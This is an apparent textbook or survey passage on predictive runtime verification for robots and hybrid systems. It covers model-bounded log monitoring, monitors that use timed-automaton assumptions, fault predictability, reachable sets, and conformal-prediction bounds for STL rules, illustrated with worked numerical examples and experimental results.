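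Both are guesses. In *Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems*, Waga, André and Hasuo (2021) instead consider every behaviour that fits both the samples and what is known about the system. They write this knowledge as a *bounding model*, which must allow everything the real system can do and may allow more. This model is a linear hybrid automaton, a state machine whose modes limit how fast each quantity can change.

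Their main example checks whether two vehicles, driving one behind the other and sending their positions to a server every 10 s, could have touched between reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both drive at between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s and each covers 80 m between two reports. The front vehicle could have driven at 7.5 m/s for 5 s and then at 8.5 m/s, so that after 5 s it was 2.5 m behind where constant speed would have put it. The rear vehicle could have done the opposite and been 2.5 m ahead, so the gap may have shrunk by up to 5 m. Contact was therefore impossible if both reports show a gap of 6 m, but it can't be ruled out if they show 4 m, even though assuming constant speed would give a constant, safe distance. With reports every 5 s, the gap could shrink by only 2.5 m, and a reported gap of 4 m would rule out contact.

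The algorithm carries out this reasoning for general models:

1. Start with all the states the model permits at the beginning. The algorithm stores them as polyhedra, shapes bounded by flat surfaces.
2. Compute all states the system could reach by the time of the next sample, and keep track of whether it could have broken the rule on the way.
3. Keep only the states that match the sample, and raise an alert if any of them has a violation in its past. Then return to step 2.

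If the monitor raises no alert, the run was safe at every instant, provided that the bounding model covers everything the system can do. An alert doesn't prove that a violation happened, because the actual run may have been a harmless one that fits the same samples, or the violation may need a movement that the model allows but the real system can't make. Each alert comes with an example of a run that breaks the rule, which an investigator can compare with other evidence.

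An imprecise model causes less error in log checking than in long-range prediction. The model's inaccuracies accumulate as a prediction extends further ahead, but each new sample in a log resets them, as Waga and colleagues point out.

The underlying problem is undecidable, so the algorithm may not finish on some inputs, though any answer it gives is correct. In experiments, Waga and colleagues' program checked logs of 100,000 samples from two vehicles in about 21 s on average, while a general-purpose tool took 227 s. The number of vehicles affects the running time far more than the length of the log does. On one set of models, a log of 100 samples took at most about 21 s with five vehicles, but between 3.5 and 7 minutes with six. With seven, the average was close to the ten-minute limit.

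Waga and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on 100 logs from a simulated robot whose velocity had to stay between −1 and 1 in each of two directions. They thinned each log to sampling intervals between 0.1 s and 1 s. Runs that came close to the limit tended to cause false alarms even at short intervals, while runs that stayed well within it could be sampled less often. The researchers consider one sample every 0.6 s reasonable for this robot if an engineer accepts false alarms on runs with a robustness of 0.15 or less.

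## Predicting violations from a model of the system's behaviour

Waga and colleagues use a model of the system to fill the gaps between log entries. A model can also extend a trace beyond its last entry. In the braking example, the limit on the robot's brakes served this purpose and made the early warning possible. If the model is a state machine, a program can examine every continuation the model allows without estimating which ones are likely.

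### Which futures count

An LTL₃ monitor considers even continuations that the system could never produce. Leucker (2012), in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, leaves those out. Let *P* be the set of executions that the monitored program can produce, and let *P̂* be a set that contains all of *P* and possibly more. For a finite trace *u* and an LTL formula φ, the predictive verdict is

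- satisfied, if *u*σ ⊨ φ for every continuation σ with *u*σ ∈ *P̂*;
- violated, if *u*σ ⊭ φ for every such σ;
- inconclusive otherwise.

A predictive monitor considers fewer continuations than an LTL₃ monitor. This can make an inconclusive verdict conclusive, but it can't change "satisfied" to "violated" or the reverse. The predictive monitor therefore reaches its verdicts no later than the LTL₃ monitor.

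If *P̂* contains every possible sequence, the definition gives LTL₃ again. If *P̂* equals *P*, the verdict on the empty trace already determines whether all executions of the program satisfy φ. This is the model checking problem, so the monitor is also subject to state explosion. Leucker suggests a simplified model between these extremes, which allows every execution of the program and some others. Conclusive verdicts are still correct because the model includes every real execution, and the extra ones can only delay a verdict.

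The predictive monitor's construction differs from the LTL₃ construction in one step. Before the emptiness check, it combines each of the automata for φ and ¬φ with the model, so that each product automaton accepts only sequences that both the original automaton and the model allow. In the worst case, the size of the finished monitor also grows exponentially with the size of the model.

*Predictive Runtime Verification of Timed Properties* (Pinisetty, Jéron and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to rules with deadlines. Its monitors also report the earliest and latest times at which a rule could still be violated or satisfied. *Predictive Runtime Enforcement* (Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, 2016) uses prediction to change a system's output, not only judge it.

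Early verdicts don't always need a model. In the stop button example, the conflict between two rules was enough.

### Other meanings of "predictive"

Grosen and colleagues call a monitor "time predictive" if it adds to each inconclusive verdict the minimum time before it could report "satisfied" and the minimum time before it could report "violated". In their example, a *b* must occur between 20 and 40 time units after the start. If another event arrives at 5.1, the monitor could report "satisfied" after 14.9 more time units at the earliest, and "violated" after 34.9. In the braking example, the minimum wait for "violated" at 12.5 s is 0.3 s. The wait for "satisfied" is infinite because the robot could always break the rule later.

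Querying the monitor before the shorter waiting time has passed gives no new information, so knowing the waiting times saves work. They don't indicate which verdict is more likely, and a waiting time of zero doesn't mean that a verdict has arrived. For "some *b* occurs at least 5 time units after the start", the time to "satisfied" is zero from time 5 onwards, since a *b* could come at any moment, but the verdict stays inconclusive until one does. With a nondeterministic automaton, the algorithm may report a waiting time that is too short. In their later paper on monitorability, Grosen and colleagues prove that exact times are computable for deterministic timed Muller automata.

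Researchers who work on concurrent programs use "predictive" in another sense, for analysis that uses one run to find errors that could occur in others. Suppose one part of a robot's software writes the position of a new obstacle and another part reads it to plan a path, but nothing forces the write to come first. In the recorded run the write came first and the path was safe, but in another run the planner might read the old position. The tool in *Runtime Verification with the RV System* builds a causal model from one observed run and checks the other runs that this model allows, so it can warn of a violation even if the observed run had none. It also looks for common concurrency errors such as data races, in which parts of a program access the same data in an uncontrolled order.

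### Monitoring under an assumption

Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, give the most complete method for rules with deadlines. The engineer writes the rule in MITL and describes what the system can do with a timed automaton, the assumption. The monitor considers all executions that fit both the assumption and the observations up to the current time, and returns one of four verdicts:

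- out-of-model, if there is no such execution;
- satisfied, if there are some and all of them satisfy the rule;
- violated, if there are some and none of them satisfies the rule;
- inconclusive otherwise.

The out-of-model verdict handles logs that contradict the model, for which the older three-verdict definition can give contradictory results. Suppose the robot's logged speed drops from 0.8 to 0.2 m/s within a tenth of a second, but the model limits braking to 2 m/s². The model then allows no continuation of the log, so any statement about "every continuation" is vacuously true. Read literally, the older definition would return "satisfied" for both the braking rule and its negation.

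The observations can be incomplete. Each one combines a condition, a time interval and a count, such as "exactly one *stop* between 8 and 10" or "any number of *fault* events between 1 and 11". An engineer writes the second to declare that the monitor can't observe faults, since it leaves open whether any occurred.

Before the run starts, the program prepares three automata: the assumption alone, its product with the automaton for the rule, and its product with the automaton for the rule's negation. In each, it finds the states from which the automaton can still accept an infinite continuation, and stores them as zones. During the run it repeats these steps:

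1. Update the set of states that each automaton could be in, given the new observation and the current time. The old set is enough for this, so the program doesn't have to read the trace again.
2. If the assumption can't continue from any of its possible states, return "out-of-model".
3. If the product with the negation can't continue, return "satisfied", because no allowed execution breaks the rule.
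4. If the product with the rule can't continue, return "violated".
5. Otherwise, return "inconclusive".

### Ten events and one deadline

In their first experiment, Cimatti and colleagues monitor a system that produces ten events in a fixed order, with 50 to 100 time units between consecutive events. The tenth event must come within 675 time units of the first. Such a system could be a robot that works through a fixed sequence of assembly steps.

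Let the first event occur at time 0. After the seventh event, the three remaining gaps take between 150 and 300 time units in total. If the seventh event comes at 370, the tenth comes by 670, and the verdict is "satisfied". If the seventh comes at 530, the tenth can't come before 680, and the verdict is "violated". If the seventh comes at 450, the tenth could come at any time from 600 to 750, so the verdict is "inconclusive".

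The algorithm reaches the same answers with two clocks. Clock *x* measures the time since the last event and *y* the time since the first, so *y* − *x* is the time at which the last event occurred, counted from the first. After the seventh event, the rule's product can continue only if *y* − *x* ≤ 525, and the negation's product only if *y* − *x* > 375. Both conditions hold at 450, only the first holds at 370, and only the second holds at 530.

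The monitor can also reach a verdict when time passes without an event. Suppose the seventh event comes at time 500, which leaves the verdict inconclusive. The eighth event must come by 575 for the tenth to be on time, since the two gaps between them take at least 100 time units. If the eighth hasn't come by then, the monitor can report the violation 100 time units before the tenth event's deadline.

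Cimatti and colleagues monitored a thousand random runs that obeyed the assumption. The table combines the limits for each event, which follow from the gaps, with the number of runs that first received a conclusive verdict there:

| Event | Can occur at | "Satisfied" if no later than | "Violated" if later than | Runs newly satisfied | Runs newly violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 200 to 400 | 175 (impossible) | 425 (impossible) | 0 | 0 |
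| 6th | 250 to 500 | 275 | 475 | 0 | 1 |
| 7th | 300 to 600 | 375 | 525 | 17 | 15 |
| 8th | 350 to 700 | 475 | 575 | 81 | 90 |
| 9th | 400 to 800 | 575 | 625 | 165 | 153 |
| 10th | 450 to 900 | 675 | 675 | 246 | 232 |

The monitor reached a verdict before the tenth event in 522 runs with the assumption, but in only 33 without it. None of those 33 verdicts was a prediction, because the ninth event came after 675 and the deadline had already passed. The monitor without the assumption also never reported "satisfied", because the rule applies to every occurrence of the first event and its model did not rule out another occurrence.

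Most of the early verdicts came only one event early. Of the 259 runs in which the monitor predicted a violation, 153 got the verdict at the ninth event, less than 50 time units before the deadline. The figure of 522 also depends on the chosen deadline. Nine gaps of average length take exactly 675 time units, so about half the runs are late and many stay undecided until the end. The monitor would report "satisfied" at time 0 with a deadline of 900, and "violated" at time 0 with a deadline of 449, because the assumption alone would determine the verdict.

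### Events that the monitor can't observe

An assumption can also link what the monitor observes to events it doesn't observe. In another experiment by Cimatti and colleagues, a conveyor belt moves an item from station to station. A healthy station takes 8 to 10 time units to process the item, a faulty one takes 7 to 9, and the fault is permanent. The monitor receives only *start*, *stop* and *move* signals, and it checks the rule G ¬*fault*, "there is never a fault".

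With exact timestamps, a *stop* less than 8 time units after the *start* proves a fault, while a *stop* 8.5 units after it could come from a healthy or a faulty station. Uncertain timestamps require more reasoning. Suppose the first *start* comes at time 1, the first *stop* between 8 and 10, the second *start* between 10 and 12, and the second *stop* between 16 and 18. Taken separately, each station's time could just about be normal. But if the first station were healthy, it would have stopped at 9 at the earliest, and under the model the second *start* would have come at 11 or later. A healthy second station would then have stopped at 19 or later. The second *stop* came by 18, so at least one station was faulty.

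In a thousand simulated runs of a faulty belt, every timestamp had an uncertainty of 2 time units. The monitor detected a fault after two signals in 93 runs and fairly early in most runs, but in one run it did so only after 77 signals. Without the assumption, it could never have detected a fault, because nothing would connect the signals to the fault.

Their third experiment uses the same kind of deduction to predict a missed deadline. Three jobs share two machines that each handle one job at a time, and all three must finish within 2 time units. One job takes 2 time units and the others take 1 each. If both short jobs finish before time 2, they must have overlapped and occupied both machines at once. The long job therefore can't have had a machine to itself from the start, so it will miss the deadline. The monitor can report this without observing which job uses which machine.

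This third experiment was also a test of speed, with between two and nine jobs:

| Jobs | Locations in the assumption automaton | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.1 ms |
| 5 | 352 | 2.8 ms |
| 7 | 2,368 | 38.3 ms |
| 8 | 5,888 | 198.6 ms |
| 9 | 14,336 | 1,294.6 ms |

Adding the ninth job multiplied the response time by more than six. A robot with a deadline of half a second couldn't use a monitor that takes 1.3 s to respond. Unobservable events alone slowed the monitor much less. In a sequence of 100 events, 40 of them unobservable, the longest response took 116 microseconds. The response time grew with each consecutive unobservable event, because the number of possible states grew, and it fell again at the next observable event. Even 5,000 unobservable events in a row raised it to only 32 ms.

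### A rover in a nuclear store

Engineers often write a model of a robot while they design it. Predictive Varanus, a tool by Ferrando and colleagues, reuses such a model for prediction. The model is in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a formal language that describes a system by its possible events and the orders in which they can happen. An older tool, Varanus, first checks each new event against the model and rejects the trace if the model doesn't allow the event. Otherwise, a second program looks for continuations of the trace that satisfy an LTL property and continuations that violate it. LTL needs infinite traces, so Predictive Varanus adds an endless series of *skip* events after a mission ends.

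Their test case is the rover in the simulated nuclear waste store. It measures the radiation at five waypoints, and an orange or red reading at any of them counts as high and forces it to abort. Ferrando and colleagues monitored three properties over 27 runs. For each, they compared the position of the first conclusive verdict with the later position at which the trace made the outcome explicit:

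| Run | Property | Verdict | Verdict at event | Explicit at event | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mission | The mission is completed | satisfied | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Normal mission | The rover visits all five waypoints | satisfied | 17 | 25 | 8 |
| Red reading, then abort | The mission is completed | violated | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Red reading, then abort | An abort follows every high reading | satisfied | 10 | 11 | 1 |
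| Orange reading, then abort | The mission is completed | violated | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| Red reading, then the rover carries on | The mission is completed | rejected | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The largest gain, 8, does not depend on the model. The monitor confirmed that the rover had visited all five waypoints once it reached the last one, and an LTL₃ monitor would have done the same, since the trace then contained all five moves. The gain is this large only because it is measured against the end of the mission. The smaller gains of 1 and 2 do depend on the model. Without it, a monitor could never report "violated" for completion, which is a liveness property.

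These gains are measured in events, not seconds. Two events could take several minutes if the rover has to drive back to the entry point, which would give an operator time to send another robot, but they could take only milliseconds if both are internal messages.

The paper lists the verdict in the last row as "False", but it defines a rejection as meaning only that the trace no longer matches the model. A rejection doesn't show whether the mission will be completed.

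On the rover, monitoring took 1.84 ms per event on average. Ferrando and colleagues then generated artificial models with many transitions between their states, to measure how the cost grows:

| States in the model | One-off preparation | Checking the event against the model | Prediction, per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 s | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 50 | 1.8 s | 0.3 ms | 7.6 ms |
| 100 | 25 s | 0.6 ms | 65 ms |
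| 200 | 390 to 397 s | 1.0 ms | 700 to 757 ms |

At 200 states, the monitor can process fewer than two events per second, so it would fall behind a robot that logs ten lines per second. The length of the trace makes almost no difference. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the slowness to their prototype and suggest using a faster automata library. Their explanation is plausible, since Cimatti and colleagues' C++ program needed only 38 ms for an automaton with over 2,000 locations. The two experiments used different models, though, so the comparison is rough.

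A second artificial test measured the benefit. In each trace, one event fixed the outcome, and a forced series of 1 to 20 further events followed before the outcome became explicit. The gain was always one more than the length of the series. This confirms that the monitor reports the outcome as soon as it is fixed, but the researchers determined the size of the gains when they built the traces. How much a real robot would benefit depends on how often its model allows only one way to continue.

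### When the assumption is wrong

All these experiments, except the rover runs that the monitor rejected, used traces that obeyed the model. Real systems sometimes behave in ways their designers didn't foresee. Suppose that in the sequence of ten events, the seventh comes at 370 and the machine then jams, so the eighth comes 250 time units later instead of at most 100. The last two gaps are 50 each.

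| Time | What happens | Monitor with the assumption | Monitor without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | Seventh event | satisfied | inconclusive |
| Just after 470 | Eighth event is overdue | out-of-model | inconclusive |
| 620 | Eighth event | out-of-model | inconclusive |
| Just after 675 | Deadline passes | out-of-model | violated |
| 720 | Tenth event | out-of-model | violated |

For 100 time units, the monitor wrongly reported "satisfied". It could give the out-of-model verdict only once the jam had made the eighth event late. In this example, that verdict still came 205 time units before the deadline, so an operator could have used it as a warning. A monitor that reacts only to events, without checking the clock, would have given it at time 620.

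Unlike an LTL₃ monitor, a monitor with an assumption has to keep running after a conclusive verdict. Cimatti and colleagues prove that its "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are final only as long as the observations fit the assumption, and that either can later change to "out-of-model". An "out-of-model" verdict never changes, even when the rule is plainly broken, as it is here after 675. It therefore makes sense to also run a second monitor without the assumption, whose verdicts come later but don't depend on the model.

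Worse, a false verdict about something the monitor can't observe may never turn into "out-of-model". The following example adapts one from the paper to a robot. The robot must pass a brake test in its first 10 minutes, and its brakes must not fail in the first 20. The monitor receives the test results but can't observe a brake failure, so the engineer adds the assumption that brakes never fail within 10 minutes of a passed test. The robot passes tests at minute 0, between minutes 6 and 7, and between minutes 15 and 16. Under the assumption, these tests rule out a failure before minute 25, so the monitor reports "satisfied" by minute 16. If the brakes failed at minute 12 in a way the test doesn't detect, the verdict is false, but later test results may never contradict it.

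The conveyor belt can produce the opposite error. Suppose a healthy station sometimes finishes in 7.5 time units because its motor has warmed up. The monitor wrongly reports a fault. The assumption allows a faulty station to take 7.5 time units, so the observation is consistent with it. The error becomes detectable only if a later station takes more than 9 time units, which a belt with a permanent fault could not do.

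Predictions also depend on whether the model includes malfunctions. The conveyor belt's model does, but the rover's describes only correct behaviour. After a high radiation reading, Predictive Varanus reports that the abort rule is satisfied one event before the abort happens. If a fault then sends the rover to another waypoint, the monitor rejects the trace, but it has already confirmed the rule that the rover is about to break. Ferrando and colleagues say that their verdicts don't cover unmodelled failures. A prediction of "satisfied" from a model without faults is therefore weak evidence for a rule that people's safety depends on, because such a rule is meant to catch malfunctions.

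A wider assumption is safer but less useful. If the gaps between the ten events can be anything from 40 to 120 time units, the tenth event could come as late as 730 when the seventh is at 370, and as early as 650 when the seventh is at 530, so both verdicts become "inconclusive". Allowing for a jam of 250 time units would remove nearly all early confirmations. Cimatti and colleagues prove that narrowing the assumption never makes a conclusive verdict inconclusive, but it may change "satisfied" or "violated" to "out-of-model".

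One suggestion is to take assumptions from design models or from data collected in operation. A range taken from data covers only recorded behaviour, so a thousand recorded gaps of 50 to 100 don't rule out a gap of 250.

### Whether a fault can be foreseen at all

Even with a perfect model, a warning may be impossible because the observations before a fault also fit runs in which the fault never occurs. Engineers can use the theory of predictability to check for this before building a monitor. Genc and Lafortune first developed the theory for systems in which only the order of events matters. *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems* (Cassez and Grastien, 2013) extended it to timed automata.

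A fault is *k*-predictable if an observer can always announce it at least *k* time units before it occurs, without ever raising a false alarm. A fault is not *k*-predictable if a run with the fault looks the same to the observer as a run without it until less than *k* time units before the fault. The observer would have to either raise a false alarm in the run without the fault or give too little warning in the run with it.

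Their example could describe a robot's motor controller. In a healthy run, the controller passes an internal test, hidden from the observer, before time 1. It then sends a start-up message by time 1 and a heartbeat signal before time 2. In a failing run, it sends the start-up message at time 1 and an error code at time 3, and it shuts down between times 5 and 6.

An observer that uses only the order of the messages can't tell the two runs apart until the error code arrives, and the next event is the shutdown. With a clock, the observer can detect the failure at time 2 from the missing heartbeat. The shutdown can't come before time 5, so the fault is 3-predictable. If the engineer made the result of the internal test observable, the observer could detect the failure from the missing result at time 1, which adds another time unit of warning.

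For models without clocks, Genc and Lafortune found an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. Cassez and Grastien show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for models with clocks, so large models may be impractical to analyse. They also show how to compute the longest warning time an observer can guarantee.

In the sequence of ten events, no monitor can guarantee a warning before a missed deadline. If the ninth event comes at 600, the tenth may come at 675, which is on time, or at 676, which is late, and the two runs look identical until the deadline. The monitor of Cimatti and colleagues predicted 259 of the 491 late runs and left the other 232 undecided until the last event. No better algorithm could have decided those 232 at the ninth event, because under the assumption the tenth could still have been on time or late. Earlier warnings would require narrower limits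 on the gaps between events or more observations, such as sensor readings that show how far the last step has progressed.

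## Predicting violations from motion models and data

An automaton describes which events a system can produce and when. Many robot violations instead depend on distances and speeds, which change gradually. A robot moving at 2 m/s can't be at rest a tenth of a second later, so its current speed limits where it can be during the next second.

### Stopping distance

Suppose a robot has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. It moves at speed *v*, needs a reaction time *t* before its brakes engage, and then slows down at a constant rate *a*. It covers *vt* during the reaction time. Braking takes a time of *v*/*a* at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The stopping distance is therefore

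*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and a braking rate of 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 m.

The calculation covers the next 1.3 s but needs only the present speed. If *d* is the free distance ahead, the robot can still stop in time as long as *d* − 0.3*v* − *v*²/4 > 0. An engineer can put this condition inside an "always" and give it to a monitor that cannot predict. A violation then warns of a collision before it happens. The rule's robustness (the margin by which it holds) is the spare distance, which is 0.3 m for a robot moving at 2 m/s when it is 1.9 m from a wall.

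As in the braking example, the result depends on the assumed braking rate. At 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.93 m to stop and hits the wall. To predict every collision, the engineer has to assume the weakest braking and the slowest reaction that can occur.

The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.95 m in the 1.3 s the robot takes to stop, so the robot needs 3.55 m. If the monitor can't predict which way people will walk, it has to require 3.55 m of clearance from everyone in front of the robot, including those who stand still. If the robot drove at 1 m/s, it would need only 1.75 m, so slowing down early is often the easiest way to satisfy such a rule.

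### Reachable sets

The same reasoning works for more complicated movements. A *reachable set* contains every state that the system could be in at a given later time. Waga and colleagues compute such sets to fill the gaps between log entries. A predictive monitor computes them beyond the latest measurement, allowing for all human actions and disturbances within the assumed limits, and warns if a set contains a state that violates the rule. In the example above, the calculation assumes that the robot reacts and brakes, so only the person's movement can vary.

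If the real movements stay within the limits, the sets contain them, so the monitor misses no violation up to its time horizon. But a forecast has no future samples to shrink the sets, so they keep growing.

Sets of reachable positions can grow very quickly. A person who may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s could be anywhere in a circle of 7 m² after 1 s, 64 m² after 3 s and 177 m² after 5 s. A monitor that looks 5 s ahead therefore has to warn whenever somebody is within 7.5 m of where the robot will be at that time, which in a busy hall means it warns constantly. Programs usually make the sets even larger because they store them as simple shapes that must contain every reachable position.

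A shorter forecast narrows the set of predicted positions, as do stricter assumptions about how people behave. For example, Koschi, Pek and colleagues (2018) used formalised traffic rules to predict where pedestrians can go. But a pedestrian who breaks an assumed rule leaves the predicted set, and the monitor may then miss the danger.

### Giving the futures probabilities

A reachable set gives the same weight to a person suddenly sprinting at the robot as to one who keeps walking past it. A monitor can instead estimate how likely each possible future is and warn when the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold.

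Bayesian estimation updates such probabilities with each measurement. Suppose 80% of people at a corridor junction walk straight on and 20% turn towards the robot. A camera then shows somebody leaning to one side, which is three times as likely if the person is about to turn as if they are about to walk straight on. The probability of a turn rises to 0.2 × 3 / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8), or 43%. If the reachable set for a turn crosses the robot's path and the set for walking straight on doesn't, the collision risk is at most 43%. Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2020) combined Bayesian estimation with reachability analysis in broadly this way to monitor vehicles.

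Other monitors learn the probabilities from recorded traces. A simple version divides the robot's situations into a few states and counts how often each follows another. Suppose that when a robot is near a person and moving fast, one second later it is slow in 70% of cases, unchanged in 20% and in contact with the person in 10%. If a slow robot counts as safe, the probability of contact within two seconds is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 12%. *Prevent* (Babaee, Gurfinkel and Fischmeister, 2018) learns its model statistically, then uses it for prediction. Learning from traces can miss rare failures. If only one transition in 10,000 ends in contact, a log of 10,000 transitions has a 37% chance of containing no contact, and a model based on counting would then give contact a probability of zero. Babaee and other colleagues worked on learning monitors for rare failures in a 2019 follow-up.

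Neural predictive monitoring, which Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues presented in 2019, does the computationally heavy analysis before deployment. Engineers train a neural network on example states to predict whether the system can reach an unsafe state from a given state. At runtime, the monitor feeds the current state into the network and gets a prediction almost immediately. If the definition of "unsafe" changes, the engineers have to train a new network.

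A predicted 12% probability of contact is useful only if contact follows in about 12% of such cases. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that earlier monitors built on learned models or predicted trajectories could not guarantee this unless the system was exactly known or the predictor met strong assumptions. Their method works with any predictor and measures how large the predictor's errors tend to be.

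### Turning past errors into a bound

The method of Lindemann and colleagues works for STL rules whose time windows all have an upper limit. A predictor, such as a neural network trained on earlier runs, forecasts the rest of the trace from the part observed so far. The monitor then computes the rule's *predicted robustness* from the observed part and the forecast together. The *true robustness* is known only after the run ends.

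To learn how large the difference can be, the engineer sets aside some runs that played no part in training the predictor. These are the calibration runs. For each of them, the program makes a forecast at the chosen moment and computes

score = predicted robustness − true robustness.

A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic. Suppose there are 199 calibration runs, and the engineer accepts an error level of 5%. The new run will also have a score, so there are 200 scores in all. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when one sorts them by size. It therefore has a probability of 190/200, or 95%, of being among the 190 smallest. (Ties can only raise this probability.) That happens exactly when it is no larger than the 190th smallest calibration score, so this score is the bound. For *n* calibration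 runs and an error level δ, the bound *C* is the *p*th smallest score, with

*p* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If *p* is larger than *n*, the bound is infinite and the monitor can never rule out a violation. At the 5% level this happens with fewer than 19 calibration runs.

The argument holds for any predictor. A bad predictor produces large scores and therefore a large bound, so the monitor warns more often.

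Suppose the rule is that the robot stays at least 0.5 m from every person for the next 3 s, and the 190th smallest score is 0.25 m. The monitor subtracts this bound from the predicted robustness and warns unless the result is positive:

| Forecast of the smallest distance | Predicted robustness | After subtracting the bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | no warning |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | −0.05 m | warning |
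| 0.4 m | −0.1 m | −0.35 m | warning |

In the second row, the forecast shows the robot obeying the rule, but the monitor still issues a warning because a forecast error of ordinary size would be enough to change the result to a violation. The warning means that the monitor can't rule out a violation in the next 3 s, which is a much weaker claim than predicting one.

### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee limits how often the true robustness falls below the predicted robustness minus the bound. It holds on average over all runs like the calibration runs. Suppose nine runs in ten take place on an empty floor, where the forecasts are nearly perfect, and one in ten in a crowd. The bound could fail in half of the crowded runs, and the overall error would still be 5%. Statisticians call a guarantee that holds only on average *marginal* coverage, and Lindemann and colleagues note that their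 method provides only this.

The average is also taken over random draws of the calibration runs. With 199 calibration runs, the bound typically covers between 92% and 98% of future runs, depending on which runs the engineer collected. More calibration runs narrow this range.

The proof by Lindemann and colleagues gives a guarantee of at least 95% over all runs together. Their theorem can be misread as giving it for just the runs in which the monitor stays silent, because it is worded to say that the rule holds with a probability of at least 95% if the predicted robustness exceeds the bound. In 1,000 runs, the guarantee allows about 50 in which the monitor stays silent and the robot then breaks the rule. If the monitor is silent in only 100 runs, the robot could break the rule in half of them.

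The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either, because a monitor that always warns never misses a violation and so satisfies any error level. An error level of 5% also guarantees almost nothing when violations are rare. If 1% of runs break the rule, a monitor that never warns is wrong in only 1% of runs. To guarantee that the monitor catches nine in ten of those violations, the error level would have to be 0.1%, which takes at least 999 calibration runs.

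The calculation also covers only one forecast per run, made at a fixed moment, whereas a robot's monitor makes a new forecast several times a second. If ten forecasts each have an error level of 5%, at least one could be wrong in up to half of all runs. The engineer could calibrate on the largest score in each run, which restores the guarantee for the whole run but gives a larger bound.

### An aircraft and a car

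Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on simulations. In the first, an F-16 fighter performs a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, and the rule is that it stays above 750 m for the next 2 s. In the second, a self-driving car takes a long left turn. One rule says that it must stay within 2.25 units of the centre of the lane once it has driven for 10 s. The other says that, whenever it is at least 1.25 from the centre, it must return within 5 s and then stay closer than that for 5 s. Two different neural networks took turns at steering. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, a mathematical function that keeps a system away from unsafe states. The error level was 5%, and each row of the table covers 100 test runs:

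| System and rule | Calibration runs | Runs with an error within the bound | Violations without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, altitude | 5,680 | 96 | 0 |
| Car (imitation), stay in lane | 200 | 95 | 1 |
| Car (barrier function), stay in lane | 200 | 95 | 0 |
| Car (imitation), return to centre | 200 | 98 | 1 |
| Car (barrier function), return to centre | 200 | 92 | 2 |

The 92 in the last row is below the guaranteed 95, but chance alone can easily produce such a difference with 100 test runs and 200 calibration runs. The last column shows few missed violations, but a monitor that warned all the time would miss none, so this result doesn't establish that the warnings were useful.

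The same predictor worked for both of the car's rules because it forecasts the car's movement rather than the verdict. Changing a rule therefore requires new scores but no retraining, whereas neural predictive monitoring requires retraining.

Because a single bound on the robustness doesn't show which part of the rule is at risk of being violated or when, Lindemann and colleagues also offer an indirect method. It bounds the position error separately at each future time step, draws a ball of that radius around each forecast position, and evaluates the rule for the worst point in each ball. The result can show, for example, that the altitude requirement is at risk 1.5 s from now, and a controller can use this information.

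This extra information requires more calibration runs. For all the balls to be right together with 95% probability, the method divides the remaining 5% by the number of steps. The aircraft has 200 steps, so each ball gets an error level of 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the formula selects the largest error in any of them. The indirect method was therefore more cautious on the aircraft, and the car's 200 calibration runs were too few to use it.

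### When deployment differs from calibration

Engineers usually collect calibration runs in a simulator or on a test floor. The real floor may be more crowded, in which case the new score is no longer guaranteed to be equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) restore the guarantee when the engineer knows a limit on how much the two settings differ.

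One of the measures they use is the *total variation distance*, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between calibration and deployment. Suppose it is at most ε. A forecast error that exceeds the bound in 3% of calibration conditions can then exceed it in at most 3% + ε of real ones. To keep the error at δ in deployment, the engineer has to aim for δ − ε in calibration. For this measure, the general formula of Zhao and colleagues reduces to choosing the score with the number

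*p* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

For the example with 199 runs and an error level of 5%, this gives:

| Largest difference ε | Score that serves as the bound | Fewest runs for a finite bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190th smallest | 19 |
| 0.02 | 194th smallest | 33 |
| 0.04 | 198th smallest | 99 |
| 0.045 | the largest | 199 |
| 0.05 | none | no number is enough |

Once ε reaches δ, the bound is infinite no matter how many runs the engineer collects. This is a severe limit for rules about people's safety, because they need a small error level, which allows only a tiny difference between the simulator and the world.

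In a small experiment, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the altitude of one simulated F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in the test. They estimated the difference between calibration and test at 0.142 and aimed for 80% coverage. With 2,000 calibration runs, the corrected bound was the 1,885th smallest score instead of the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached the desired coverage only with the correction. The indirect methods also reached it without the correction because they are already very conservative.

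The larger test used a simulated Franka robot arm that must carry a box to a target and present it to a human inspector on the way, moving slowly near the inspector. Between calibration and deployment, the only change was a shift of the box's starting area by 1 cm in each of two directions. The estimated difference was 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect methods, again with a target of 80%. The test excluded runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box, so the monitor was not tested on one of the more likely failures in such a task.

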